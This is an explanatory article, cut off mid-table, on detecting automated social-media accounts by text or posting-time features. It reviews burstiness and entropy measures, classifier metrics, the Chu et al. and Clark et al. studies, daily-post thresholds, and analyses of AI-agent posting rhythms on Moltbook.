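# Detecting social bots on Twitter by what accounts write or by when, how often and how long they post

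## What social bots are and which signals can give them away

A social bot is a social media account whose posts or interactions are wholly or partly automated. On Twitter, which became X in July 2023, such accounts publish earthquake alerts and sports scores, repeat political slogans, advertise goods and follow strangers to gain followers in return. Many run through the platform's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs publish posts. Computer scientists began to study social bots in the early 2010s, at about the time the bots first appeared in election campaigns. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, describe a small network of automated accounts that smeared a candidate in the 2010 Massachusetts special election.

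A detector can look for bots using the wording of posts, or using only how often an account posts, whether it pauses as people do, and how long it has existed. Either approach needs a clear definition of a bot, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, define a social bot as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, while trying to imitate them and perhaps change how they behave. Later papers often cite this definition. It excludes an account that only posts the temperature every hour, because that account doesn't imitate anyone. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected 18 academic definitions and objected that many of them build malice into the term. They instead define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or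 that forms and dissolves relationships, whatever its purpose. This definition is more practical for detection because a list of timestamps contains no information about motive.

### Cyborgs, spam, trolls and permitted automation

A cyborg is an account that a person and a program both operate. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, described a typical case in which someone registers an account, sets a feed tool to post news while they are away, and comes back from time to time to talk with friends. Gorwa and Guilbeault found no accepted threshold for how much automation makes an account a cyborg. They asked whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets through the TweetDeck application, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically under occasional supervision. Ng and Carley set a low threshold, counting an account as a cyborg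 if a person uses a bot to post in bulk from it.

The boundary between bots and humans affects every accuracy figure in the field. Researchers who label accounts only as "bot" or "human" must put cyborgs in one of those classes or leave them out. Ferrara and colleagues thought that detectors based on account features could not find cyborgs, although Chu and colleagues had already built a system with "cyborg" as a separate class.

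Spam is not always automated. Chu and colleagues define it by its content, as malicious, phishing or unsolicited commercial material, and a person can paste scam links by hand. They still treated spam text as evidence of automation, because they had seen very few people post it manually. That is a reasonable clue, but a detector that relies heavily on it will find spammers and miss automated accounts that advertise nothing. The usual terms add to the confusion. The review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) lists spambots, social bots, sybil bots (automated accounts with forged identities) and cyborgs as types. These names variously describe a purpose, a false identity or a way of sharing control, so one account could fit several types.

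Paid human trolls are not bots. The Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, reportedly employed hundreds of people to write under invented names. Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that British and American journalists called these accounts "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, and they recommend "sockpuppet" for a fake account under manual control. Because paid writers stop work to eat and sleep, a detector that looks for mechanical timing would probably classify them correctly as human. A detector trained on the text of propaganda might recognize their posts as propaganda but mistake the accounts for bots.

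X also allows plenty of automation. Its *Automation rules* (April 2026 version) permit automatic posts drawn from outside sources such as weather data or news feeds. They forbid automated likes, unsolicited automated replies and near-identical posts across several accounts, and they require X's prior written approval for AI reply bots. X's guidelines for developers list separate weather accounts for New York and Los Angeles as acceptable. They require an automated account to carry a label, name its operator in the profile and link to an account that a person manages. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label lets readers know that no human runs the account. Detection is still needed because an operator who wants to deceive can leave the label off.

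A weather account and a spam account that both post on an hourly timer leave the same pattern of timestamps. Calling an account automated therefore doesn't mean it broke a rule, and a platform that treats the two as equivalent will remove useful accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault give the example of ImpostorBuster, a bot built to counter antisemitism. Twitter removed it, apparently because of how it operated and without regard to its purpose. Bots built with harmless intent can still do harm. Ferrara and colleagues note that after the Boston Marathon bombing, bots spread false accusations by retweeting unverified posts.

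### Text, timing and account history

Text features measure the wording of posts or the profile description, such as vocabulary, repetition and the share of posts with links. Timing features come from the timestamps of an account's actions, and a program can compute them without analyzing any text. Account-history features are profile facts that build up over time, such as the account's age, follower count and average number of posts per day since it opened.

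Detectors also use evidence other than text and timing. Ferrara and colleagues sort features into six classes: network, user, friends, timing, content and sentiment. Content and sentiment features both come from text. User and friends features are largely profile facts about the account and its contacts. Many working detectors also include network features, which describe who retweets or mentions whom, but these fall outside the comparison between what accounts write and when they write it.

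An operator can forge any of these signals, though some take more effort than others. Bots have long copied their posts from real people, and language models can now write new ones. A scheduler can imitate a working day, and a rented account comes with years of real history. *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015) warned that spam programs already followed the human daily cycle and that spammers rented legitimate users' accounts for short bursts of posting.

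The word "behavioural" is ambiguous in this literature because papers apply it to both timing and account history. Chu and colleagues use "tweeting behavior" for how often and how regularly an account posts, and treat "account properties" separately. Ferrara and colleagues include account age and user name length in a chart of the user behaviours that best separate bots from people, although neither is something an account does. "Metadata" is also a broad term, which in Ng and Carley's analysis includes tweets per hour, follower counts, hashtags and links.

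If a paper reports that behavioural features detect bots better than text does, the result may depend on the gaps between posts or on the bots in the sample having newly opened accounts. An operator can change a posting schedule in an afternoon but can't make a new account older, so operators who need an old account usually buy, rent or steal one. A detector that relies on account age may therefore keep working longer than one that relies on the gaps between posts.

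### Frequency, continuity and duration

Three properties of an activity record are easy to run together.

Frequency is the number of posts or other actions per unit of time, commonly measured in posts per day. The result depends on which days are counted. In *Can Twitter Be Used to Acquire Reliable Alerts Against Novel Cyber Attacks?*, Arikkat, Vinod and colleagues (2023) sorted accounts that share security warnings into automated and human ones. They divided each account's total posts by its age and classed the result as a timing feature, though it also depends on account history. An account that published 1,000 posts in ten days and then kept silent for 990 would average one post per day, even though it posted 100 per day while active. Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real bots, which tweeted faster than people when active but had posted less over their lifetimes, because many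 had gone into long hibernation or Twitter had suspended them.

Continuity is how an account's activity is spread over hours and days. The longest gap between posts within a day gives a rough idea of whether there is a person behind the account who sleeps. The number of active hours is how many of the 24 clock hours contain at least one post. Both measures are more informative over several weeks than on one day, since a person may stay up through an election night. Measures with similar names can be calculated differently. Arikkat and colleagues, for example, define "idle hours" as the longest gap divided by the total number of posts, so a person who posts often gets a low value even if they sleep eight hours a night.

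Duration can mean an account's age, measured from its creation to the present, or its span of activity, measured from its first post to its last. The two are close for most regular users, but an account opened in 2014 and used only in March 2026 has an age of about twelve years and a span of at most a month.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

For a finer view of continuity, researchers work with inter-post intervals, the times between successive posts by the same account. The simplest summary compares their spread with their average:

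coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

It is 0 when all intervals are equal, about 1 when posts arrive at random (with the same chance at every moment), and above 1 when clusters of posts alternate with long silences.

Physicists who study human activity prefer a version that stays between fixed limits. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, proposed a scale from −1 for perfect regularity, through 0 for randomness, to 1 for extreme bursts. On it they found that emails, phone calls and library loans were bursty, while heartbeats were highly regular. The formula now in common use is

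burstiness = (standard deviation − mean) / (standard deviation + mean)

Neither number shows whether the pattern of intervals is easy to guess. Shannon entropy does. Sort the intervals into bins, for instance one minute wide, and let p be the share of intervals in each bin. Then

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

with the sum running over all bins that contain anything. The result is in bits. It is 0 if every interval falls into one bin, and it grows as the intervals spread evenly over more bins.

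Two invented accounts show why one measure is not enough. Account A posts every 60 minutes, day and night. Account B also posts 24 times a day, but it makes its posts 8 minutes apart and then stops until the same time the next day. Its day has 23 gaps of 8 minutes and one of 1,256 minutes, which add up to 24 hours.

| Measure | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 24 | 24 |
| Mean interval | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
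| Standard deviation of intervals | 0 | about 249 minutes |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | about 4.2 |
| Burstiness | −1 | about 0.61 |
| Longest gap | 1 hour | 20 hours 56 minutes |
| Active clock hours, if B starts at 9:00 | 24 | 4 |
| Entropy, in one-minute bins | 0 bits | about 0.25 bits |

Each of B's 8-minute gaps is 52 minutes below the mean, and its long gap is 1,196 minutes above it. Squaring these 24 differences, averaging them and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 249 minutes, which is 4.2 times the mean. A rule that flags accounts by posts per day cannot distinguish A from B, but any of the continuity measures can.

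Account B could still be a bot, because high burstiness rules out little more than a plain round-the-clock timer. Its burstiness is in the range expected of a person who posts over lunch, but its entropy is very low. If all 24 intervals had fallen into different bins, the entropy would have been about 4.6 bits. A person does not wait exactly 8 minutes between posts 23 times in a row, but a short script can.

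Entropy in this simple form ignores the order of the gaps between posts. An account that alternates between gaps of 10 and 50 minutes has an entropy of 1 bit, even though each gap can be predicted from the one before. Chu and colleagues therefore used conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains once the preceding gaps are known, with a correction for short records.

Short records distort burstiness as well. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (Kim and Jo, 2016) showed that with n intervals the coefficient of variation cannot exceed the square root of n − 1. With 24 intervals the maximum burstiness is about 0.65, so Account B, at 0.61, is nearly as bursty as it can be. Kim and Jo proposed a corrected measure that can reach 1 at any n, and the later review *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) presents both measures. On the corrected scale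 Account B scores about 0.93. In Kim and Jo's data, some 698 million tweets from about 5.5 million accounts in the United States, users with few tweets all stayed below the limit set by their number of intervals. A detector that applies the same burstiness cut-off to quiet and busy accounts is therefore partly measuring how much they post.

### How a classifier is trained and scored

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that assign each account to a class. Researchers start with a benchmark dataset, a collection of accounts already labeled "bot" or "human". They represent each account as a row of numbers, such as its burstiness, its age and the share of its posts with links. A learning algorithm then searches for combinations of these numbers that reproduce the labels. The finished classifier gives each new account a score, and the researchers call the account a bot if its score is above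 a threshold they choose.

The weak point of this research is its labels, because outsiders rarely know who or what runs an account, and Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that people are not especially good at telling. Chu and colleagues labelled 2,000 humans, 2,000 bots and 2,000 cyborgs by reading their tweets and profiles, and discarded the accounts they could not decide on, which left out the hard cases. Duplicate posts and suspicious links also helped to decide which accounts were labelled as bots, and the classifier then used the same text to detect them. Arikkat and colleagues gave up on manual labelling because it was too slow. They took their labels from another detector, Birdspotter, and called an account automated if its score reached 0.95. Results from a classifier trained on these labels can show at most how well it agrees with Birdspotter.

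To test a classifier, researchers run it on labelled accounts that they kept out of training. For example, a classifier tested on 100 bots and 900 people might flag 80 of the bots and 45 of the people. Recall is the share of bots that it catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of people it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, only 3.5 percentage points higher than a program would score by labelling every account human.

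Raising the threshold for labeling an account a bot usually mislabels fewer people but misses more bots. Ferrara and colleagues call false positives the worst kind of error because a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer. A researcher who wants to estimate how much of a conversation is automated may weigh the errors differently.

Precision depends on how common bots are. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 94% when tested on 500 bots and 500 people. With 100 bots among 10,000 accounts, its precision falls to about 14%, so roughly six out of seven flagged accounts belong to people. Many benchmark datasets contain about as many bots as humans. The real proportion on Twitter is disputed, and precision measured on a balanced dataset does not carry over to the platform.

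The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three bots score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two people score 0.5 and 0.2. The bot has the higher score in five of the six bot-person pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the verdicts are right, although papers sometimes call it "accuracy". It also does not give the precision or false positive rate at the threshold a platform would use.

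Many papers report scores from cross-validation, which splits one dataset into parts, trains the classifier on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until each part has served as the test. This guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but not against oddities that run through the whole dataset, such as bots that all came from one seller or opened their accounts in the same month, because the test part contains the same oddities.

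## Posting rate and regularity: the "human, bot or cyborg" study and a 2026 test on AI agents

*Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, December 2010) presented a system that sorts Twitter accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs, partly by how regularly they post. Chu and colleagues' 2012 journal version uses the same labelled accounts with a different learning algorithm. Both combine a regularity score with a spam filter and a set of account properties, so they give some idea of how much each kind of evidence contributed.

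### The accounts and their labels

The researchers crawled Twitter for a month in autumn 2009 and collected 512,407 accounts. They found most of them by picking five users at random and following chains of followers up to three links long. The other 82,984 were accounts whose tweets had just appeared on Twitter's public timeline, which brought in more active users.

To label the 6,000 accounts in the "human, bot or cyborg" benchmark, researchers usually read at least 60 tweets from each, opened the links and checked which programs had sent the tweets. They labeled an account human if it wrote something original and specific. Signs of a bot included posting only retweets or proverbs, posting automatic feed updates, sharing links that did not match the text, and following and unfollowing people in bulk. Accounts with evidence of both a person and a program were labeled cyborgs.

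The labelled accounts had posted nearly 1,400 tweets each on average, while the whole crawl yielded about 82 per account. The researchers had discarded accounts that had too few tweets to judge or did not tweet in English, so their accuracy figures describe busy English-language accounts.

### Scoring the regularity of intervals

The entropy component calculates conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next gap given the preceding gaps. It does this by sorting the gaps into bins and counting how often each sequence occurs.

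With a limited record, this calculation goes wrong for long runs. Almost every run of, say, six gaps occurs only once, and a run that occurs once has only one known continuation. The next gap then looks perfectly predictable even if the account posts at random. Chu and colleagues therefore used a correction from research on heart and nerve signals:

corrected conditional entropy = conditional entropy + (share of runs that occur only once × entropy of single gaps)

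As the runs get longer, the first term falls and the second rises. The component calculates their sum for several run lengths and keeps the lowest. An account on a timer gets a value near zero because its gaps repeat and few of its runs are unique. An irregular account doesn't get a low value at any run length.

The component skips accounts with 100 tweets or fewer because the researchers considered it nearly impossible to tell from so few whether an account is automated. It therefore misses new bots and bots that rarely post.

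In the labelled data, entropy clearly separated bots from humans. Many bots ran on timers. Bots also had the shortest average gaps between tweets, while most people left hours and some left days. Bots posted about equally every day of the week and nearly evenly through the day, with a small dip late at night. Some bot software already let users limit tweeting to chosen hours.

### Spam text and account properties

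The spam component is a text classifier like those that filter email. It cuts a tweet into units of five words, takes four word pairs from each unit, and uses those pairs to estimate how likely the tweet is to be spam. The researchers trained it on spam they found while labelling and on ordinary tweets from humans and cyborgs. They left out the harmless proverbs that some spam bots post between advertisements.

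The most useful properties in the account-properties component were the number of links per tweet and the programs that sent the tweets. Bots averaged 0.97 links per tweet and humans 0.29. About 70% of human tweets came from the Twitter website or a mobile device, while about 87% of bot tweets came through the API or from other automatic tools. The component also uses the ratio of followers to accounts followed, the safety of links, whether the account is verified, and its registration date.

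"Account properties" is a misleading name for some of these. The link ratio is a text feature. The sending program is neither text nor timing, and it is nearly direct evidence of automation, since Twitter at that time displayed the program's name below each tweet.

### Combining the components

The 2010 system used linear discriminant analysis, which gives each account a score for each class and assigns it to the class with the highest score. Each score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the account's features, with weights learned from the training accounts. Entropy had a weight of 14.3 in the human score, 9.7 in the cyborg score and 4.4 in the bot score, so irregular posting pushed an account towards "human". A higher link ratio pushed it towards "bot", with weights of −3.4, 3.3 and 8.5 respectively.

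Registration date added too little to be useful, because most accounts in every class were registered in 2009. Link safety was not useful either. Only 0.2% of the training accounts had posted links on Google's blacklist, since most spam bots advertised goods rather than spreading malware.

Chu and colleagues trained this system on half of the labelled accounts and tested it on the other half:

| Actual class | Classified as human | Classified as cyborg | Classified as bot |
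|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 949 | 51 | 0 |
| Cyborg | 98 | 828 | 74 |
| Bot | 0 | 63 | 937 |

The classifier labeled 2,714 of the 3,000 accounts correctly, or 90.5%. It never labeled a human as a bot or a bot as a human. Every mistake involved cyborgs, as one would expect of a class between the other two. A platform that acted only against accounts classified as bots would have left every human in this test alone, but one that also acted against cyborgs would have wrongly flagged 5.1% of the humans.

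The 2012 version replaced the linear formula with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the class. In cross-validation on all 6,000 accounts, it classified 96.0% correctly. It misclassified 1.4% of humans and 2.3% of bots as cyborgs, and it classified 3.3% of cyborgs as humans and 5.1% as bots.

The researchers checked the records of the misclassified accounts. Some of the misclassified humans had used phrases common in spam, such as an invitation to read about their "online marketing experience", and others had posted a little more regularly than most people. Bots passed as cyborgs mostly when their spam was too vague for the text filter to recognise. Cyborgs passed as humans when their owners often replied to followers by hand, which made the intervals between posts less regular.

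Chu and colleagues also ran both systems on the full crawl. The 2010 system classified 13.8% of accounts as bots and the 2012 system 10.5%, a difference of about 17,000 accounts. The choice of algorithm can change the estimated share of bots this much even when the training accounts come from the same labelled set.

### Which component did most

Chu and colleagues also trained the 2012 classifier on one feature at a time. Entropy alone gave 82.8% accuracy, and the next highest figure they discuss was 74.9%, for the link ratio. Guessing would give 33.3%, because the three classes were the same size. Accuracy was 96.0% with all the features and 88.9% without the link ratio and the sending programs.

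Regularity was therefore the best single signal, and most of the remaining gain came from links and the programs used to send tweets. The study reported no test with entropy removed, so it is unclear how much worse the system would have performed without it. The difference could be small if the other features carry much of the same information.

The entropy result is also more trustworthy. The researchers used links and the programs that sent the tweets to label the accounts, but their labeling criteria did not mention the gaps between tweets.

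They nevertheless expected the other two features to last longer. They wrote that a bot could imitate human timing, but only by tweeting much less often. They thought links were harder to give up, because a spammer limited to 140 characters had to send readers to another site. That argument applies to advertising, but a bot that repeats a political slogan doesn't need a link, and a longer character limit gives any bot more room to do without one.

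### Hour and interval without any text

Timestamps also show the hour at which an account posts. In *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication Enable Distinction between Human, Corporate and Robot*, Tavares and Faisal (2013) tested how well posting hours and the intervals between posts alone can distinguish the three kinds of account. They also described the results for general readers in The Conversation.

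The researchers chose 100 personal accounts, 100 managed by large corporations and 100 bots from online lists. They dropped accounts that gave no time zone, because they needed each user's local time. This left 86 personal accounts, 91 managed accounts and 67 bots, with about 165,000 tweets in total. Personal accounts grew busier through the day and peaked at 9 p.m. Managed accounts tweeted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., with a dip at noon. Bots either posted at a steady rate around the clock or concentrated their tweets in one or a few hours.

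For each class, Tavares and Faisal worked out how likely a tweet was to come at each hour and after each length of gap. They classified a new account by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over its tweets and choosing the class with the highest total. With 67 accounts in each class, they got these results in cross-validation:

| Information used | Accounts classified correctly |
|---|---|
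| Interval only | 54.2% |
| Hour only | 70.6% |
| Hour and interval, treated as independent | 73.1% |
| Hour and interval, treated as related | 52.7% |

The last method did badly, probably because it needs an estimate for every combination of hour and interval, and there were too few tweets to make those estimates reliable. In a separate test that trained on 70% of the accounts, the best method reached 75.8%, which The Conversation reported as 75%.

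Most of the result came from the hour of posting, and intervals added only 2.5 percentage points. Chu and colleagues got 82.8% from entropy, which uses intervals differently. Entropy compares an account's intervals with its own earlier ones, so it can detect a timer whether it is set to 10 minutes or 3 hours. Tavares and Faisal compared each account with the average pattern of its class. Bots have no common pattern, since each operator chooses a different schedule, and the study's forecasts of the next tweet were worse for bots than for people.

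The study also gives a reason to doubt the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of intervals divided by their mean. For humans, bots and cyborgs alike, the spread rose roughly in proportion to the mean. The ratio varied little between accounts, so a cut-off on it would have separated these bots from people poorly.

Tavares and Faisal considered their result only slightly worse than the 82.8% to 94.9% of "content-based" classification. Those figures come from the 2010 system of Chu and colleagues, which correctly classified 82.8% of cyborgs and 94.9% of humans, and which already used timing. The comparison also favours Tavares and Faisal because their managed accounts belonged to well-known corporations and their bots were on public lists, so few of these accounts can have been trying to pass as ordinary users.

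### Fixed limits on posts per day

A simpler method is to flag every account that posts more than a fixed number of times per day. It needs no training data, which made it popular with researchers who had to report on an election within days.

The best-known limit is 50 posts a day, used by the Project on Computational Propaganda, a research group with members at Oxford. In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) collected 18.9 million tweets with election hashtags from November 1 to 9, 2016. They called an account highly automated if it had tweeted at least 450 times with one of those hashtags, an average of 50 a day over the nine days. Only 4,160 of the 3.7 million accounts, about one in 900, met this threshold, but they produced 17.9% of the tweets, or about 90 election tweets a day each. The top 20 accounts averaged more than 1,300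 a day.

A rate of 1,300 tweets a day, or more than one a minute for 16 hours, is hard to explain without software. In *The Rise of Computational Propaganda*, Frauenfelder describes "Girl 4 Trump USA", an account that was silent for its first week and then averaged 1,289 tweets a day. It had tweeted 34,800 times before Twitter removed it. Any daily limit in common use would have flagged it on its first active day.

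Fifty tweets a day is much weaker evidence. That is one tweet every 19 minutes over a 16-hour day, and a person who mainly retweets can do it in a few short sessions. Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledged that very active people might reach the limit, especially by retweeting, and that the 4,160 accounts were probably not all bots. In their abstract, they still described the result as "political bot activity" at an all-time high. They also reported that highly automated accounts sent about five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one. If many of those accounts belonged to enthusiastic people, the ratio partly measures enthusiasm, but the researchers could not check this because they had no labelled accounts.

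The same group's study of Britain's EU referendum, *Bots, #Strongerin, and #Brexit* (Howard and Kollanyi, 2016), has a similar problem. It found that less than 1% of the sampled accounts had generated almost a third of the messages, but such uneven posting is normal on social media and does not show which of the busiest accounts were bots.

Journalists have used a higher limit. First Draft's *How to spot a bot (or not)* treats 100 tweets a day as a possible sign of automation but warns that reporters, news organisations, people who comment live on a sports match and people who answer customers for an airline may exceed it. First Draft therefore combines the limit with other indicators, such as a recent creation date, a user name with random digits, a missing profile picture and posting only at certain hours. According to First Draft, no single indicator is proof, but ten together make an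 account very likely to be inauthentic.

Adding up indicators works less well when they tend to occur together. A newcomer who accepts a suggested user name and hasn't yet filled in a profile will match four or five of them on the first day. Some indicators also fit ordinary habits. An account may post only at certain hours because its owner tweets on the train to work, or at night because its owner works nights.

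Fixed limits also miss any bot that posts slowly. A bot that posts once an hour makes 24 posts a day, which is below both limits. An operator with 100 accounts can publish 1,000 messages a day with 10 posts from each, far below 50 per account. Kollanyi and colleagues noted that some bots lie dormant until someone activates them.

The results also depend on what researchers count and how long they sample. The 2016 rule counted only tweets with the chosen hashtags, so an account that posted 200 times a day but used the hashtags in only 40 of those tweets would not be flagged. An account that tweeted 400 times on Election Day and then stopped would also stay below the threshold of 450. The collection reached Twitter's cap on free data that day, so the true totals were higher than the recorded ones. In the group's shorter samples around the three debates, highly automated accounts produced 23%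 to 27% of the tweets. The group attributed the lower election figure partly to the longer period and partly to operators who switched off their bots after the vote.

### Testing regularity on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. A mechanism called the heartbeat wakes each OpenClaw agent at set intervals to read the forum, and the agent may then post or comment. An agent's owner can also tell it to post at any time. Almost all activity on Moltbook is automated to some degree, so researchers can use the site to test whether automated accounts post regularly.

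In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the regularity of posting to identify which agents were acting on their own. Li assumed that an agent left to its heartbeat would post at fairly even intervals of four hours or more, and that a person prompting it would disturb this rhythm. Li therefore classed agents as autonomous if the coefficient of variation of their posting intervals was below 0.5, and as human-influenced if it was above 1.0. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts in the first 14 days, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.0. Li concluded that people were behind most of the posts that had made Moltbook famous, such as those where agents claimed to be conscious or founded a religion.

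As on Twitter, even intervals between posts point to a machine and uneven ones to a person, but here the person is prompting an AI agent. Li could not check the cut-offs because none of the agents were known to be either autonomous or prompted by a person.

The lower cut-off seems too strict. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions has a coefficient of variation of about 0.71, even if no person intervenes. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of the occasions. The agents that Li classified as autonomous also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while an agent that posts once every four hours can post only six times a day.

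The higher cut-off can also misclassify agents when the record includes an outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline during the study, for 44 hours according to Li, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with sixty normal gaps and one 48-hour gap for the outage, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.2. It would count as human-influenced unless the researcher removed the outage from the record. In Li's results, the autonomous share rose from 9.2% for January 30 to February 2, when the outage began, to 47.9% for February 3 to 6.

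Li treats the outage as the main validation of the method. When Moltbook came back, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li takes this to show that agents with human operators returned first. Li contradicts this elsewhere, explaining the high autonomous share of February 3 to 6 by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconnection and came back before the human operators. Li's other checks don't support the method either, since neither the content of posts nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts were significantly associated with regularity.

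### The busiest agents were irregular

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, calculated the same coefficient for Moltbook and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Their sample was the 100 agents with the most posts and comments among those still active at the end of a 40-day period. By their cut-off of 0.7, 99 were irregular. The median gap between these agents' actions was below four minutes, and for many it was below one minute. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that these were programs sending actions in batches and then falling idle.

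| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 14 days | 40 days |
| Accounts | 9,838 authors with five or more posts | The 100 most active agents that were still active at the end |
| Actions | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Regular | Below 0.5 | Below 0.3, with 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate" |
| Irregular | Above 1.0 | 0.7 or above |
| Share irregular | 54.8% | 99% |
| Explanation of irregular timing | A person prompts the agent | A program acts in bursts |

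The choice of which actions to count can by itself reverse an account's classification. A hypothetical agent might wake every four hours, publish one post and then add five comments 10 seconds apart, all without human intervention. If a researcher counts only posts, every gap is four hours and the coefficient of variation is 0. With comments included, each cycle has five gaps of 10 seconds and one of almost four hours, which gives a coefficient of about 2.2 and a median gap of 10 seconds. Li's method would correctly classify this agent as autonomous, and the method of Zerhoudi and colleagues would correctly classify it as irregular.

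The figures also depend on which accounts each study included. Zerhoudi and colleagues selected agents for the number of their actions, which favours accounts with very short gaps, so their figures do not describe the typical agent. Li's sample is broader, but it includes authors with only five posts, and the four gaps between them are too few to say much about a rhythm. Such an author also can't reach a coefficient above 2, however erratic its posting, because of the limit that Kim and Jo described.

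Li describes the heartbeat as a minimum of four hours between visits to Moltbook, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a check every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi's team also found that the site changed its instructions to agents six times during the 40 days they studied, so the interval researchers should expect may vary from week to week.

Given these results, an account that posts at nearly equal intervals for weeks is very probably running on a schedule, but irregular intervals are not evidence of a person. Software that starts up, does several things in a row and then goes idle also produces them, so a detector that clears Twitter accounts for posting irregularly would miss bots built this way.

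Speed has a similar limit, but extreme speed is stronger evidence. Among the 100 agents, 142,573 of 545,833 gaps, or 26%, were shorter than one second. No one can write comments that fast by hand. Li also found four accounts that made 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study. Nearly all of their activity fell on February 5, when together they posted more than one comment per second. Very short gaps over thousands of actions establish that software is at work, but not whether a person started it. Li believed that a human operator ran all four accounts. Slow posting is not evidence either way, because any program can be set to wait between posts.

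Entropy might work better on these agents than the coefficient of variation does. In the example with one post and five comments, five of every six gaps fall into the same one-minute bin and the sixth is always the same length. The entropy is only about 0.65 bits, and knowing the preceding gaps leaves almost no uncertainty about the next one. The agent would therefore count as highly regular by the measure that Chu and colleagues used in 2010, although its coefficient of variation is far above both studies' cut-offs for irregular timing. Real agents are less regular than this because they don't comment the same number of times on every visit, and an operator can also raise the entropy by adding random delays.

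## Wording alone: classifying accounts by the text of their posts

Adding random delays to a bot's schedule doesn't change what it writes, so it doesn't affect a detector that uses only the wording of posts. Eric Clark and colleagues at the University of Vermont built such a detector in *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text*. They wanted to remove automated tweets from data for public-health research, where e-cigarette advertising, for example, could distort a study of what people think. This meant removing bots that Twitter permits, such as weather bots, as well as spam bots, so they counted both as automated.

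The researchers distrusted metadata, such as posting times, follower counts and account age, because spammers had learned to imitate it or to rent accounts that already had it. A short burst of spam from a rented account hardly alters the account's age, followers or average posting rate. The spam's wording may still differ from the owner's earlier tweets, and a classifier that processes tweets in chronological order could detect the change. Text also exists on every platform, while measures such as retweets are specific to Twitter. The researchers added that bots could not hide from a text classifier by manipulating their profiles, although some already copied other people's writing.

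### Dissimilarity, new words and links

The first measure is how much an account's tweets differ from one another. For each pair of tweets, a program finds the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates

dissimilarity = (length of tweet 1 + length of tweet 2 − 2 × length of shared sequence) / (length of tweet 1 + length of tweet 2)

The result is 0 for identical tweets and 1 for tweets with no characters in common. An account's score is the average over all pairs. Suppose a weather bot posts these three tweets, each 22 characters long:

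- Leeds: 11C, wind 5 mph
- Leeds: 14C, wind 8 mph
- Leeds: 12C, wind 3 mph

Any two of these posts differ in two digits and share the other 20 characters, so each pair scores (22 + 22 − 40) / 44, or 0.09, and so does the account. A person might post "my train is late again" and "who ate the last bagel", which are also 22 characters each. These posts have no word in common, but their longest shared sequence has 10 characters, counting spaces, so the pair scores 24/44, or 0.55. Unrelated English sentences score well below 1 because they use the same common letters. The classifier therefore compares an account's score with the typical human score.

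The shared sequence can have gaps, although the paper's supplement calls it a "substring", which normally means an unbroken run of characters. The longest unbroken run shared by the first two Leeds tweets has only 8 characters, and using it would raise their score from 0.09 to 0.64 and hide the template.

The second measure describes how quickly an account runs out of new words. Clark and colleagues calculated the average number of words between an account's nth new word and the next one, over random orderings of its text. One divided by this gap is the rate of new words, which falls roughly as

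rate of new words ∝ n^(−γ)

They estimated the decay parameter γ (gamma) from the last third of the curve. If two accounts both introduce a new word every 4 words when they have used 100 different ones, then by the time they have used 400, an account with a γ of 0.5 introduces a new word every 8 words, and an account with a γ of 1 every 16. The Leeds bot soon introduces no new words except numbers. Bots that copy headlines have much larger vocabularies, but the researchers found that even these did not fully match the human rate.

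The third measure is the average number of links per tweet, which the program found by counting occurrences of "http:". Most links now begin with "https:", so anyone reusing the method would have to change the search string.

The researchers then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each measure among human accounts. They classified an account as automated if it was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the human mean. This approach can catch new kinds of bots because it only needs measurements of human accounts. It will also flag people who write in unusual ways.

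### The labeled accounts and the error rates

Clark's team used the 1,000 accounts that posted the most tweets with GPS coordinates between April and July 2014. Two evaluators read each account's tweets until they noticed signs of automation, and labeled the account human if they found none. They sorted the automated accounts into three kinds. The numbers below follow from the disagreement rates the paper gives for each kind.

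| Kind | What it posted | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
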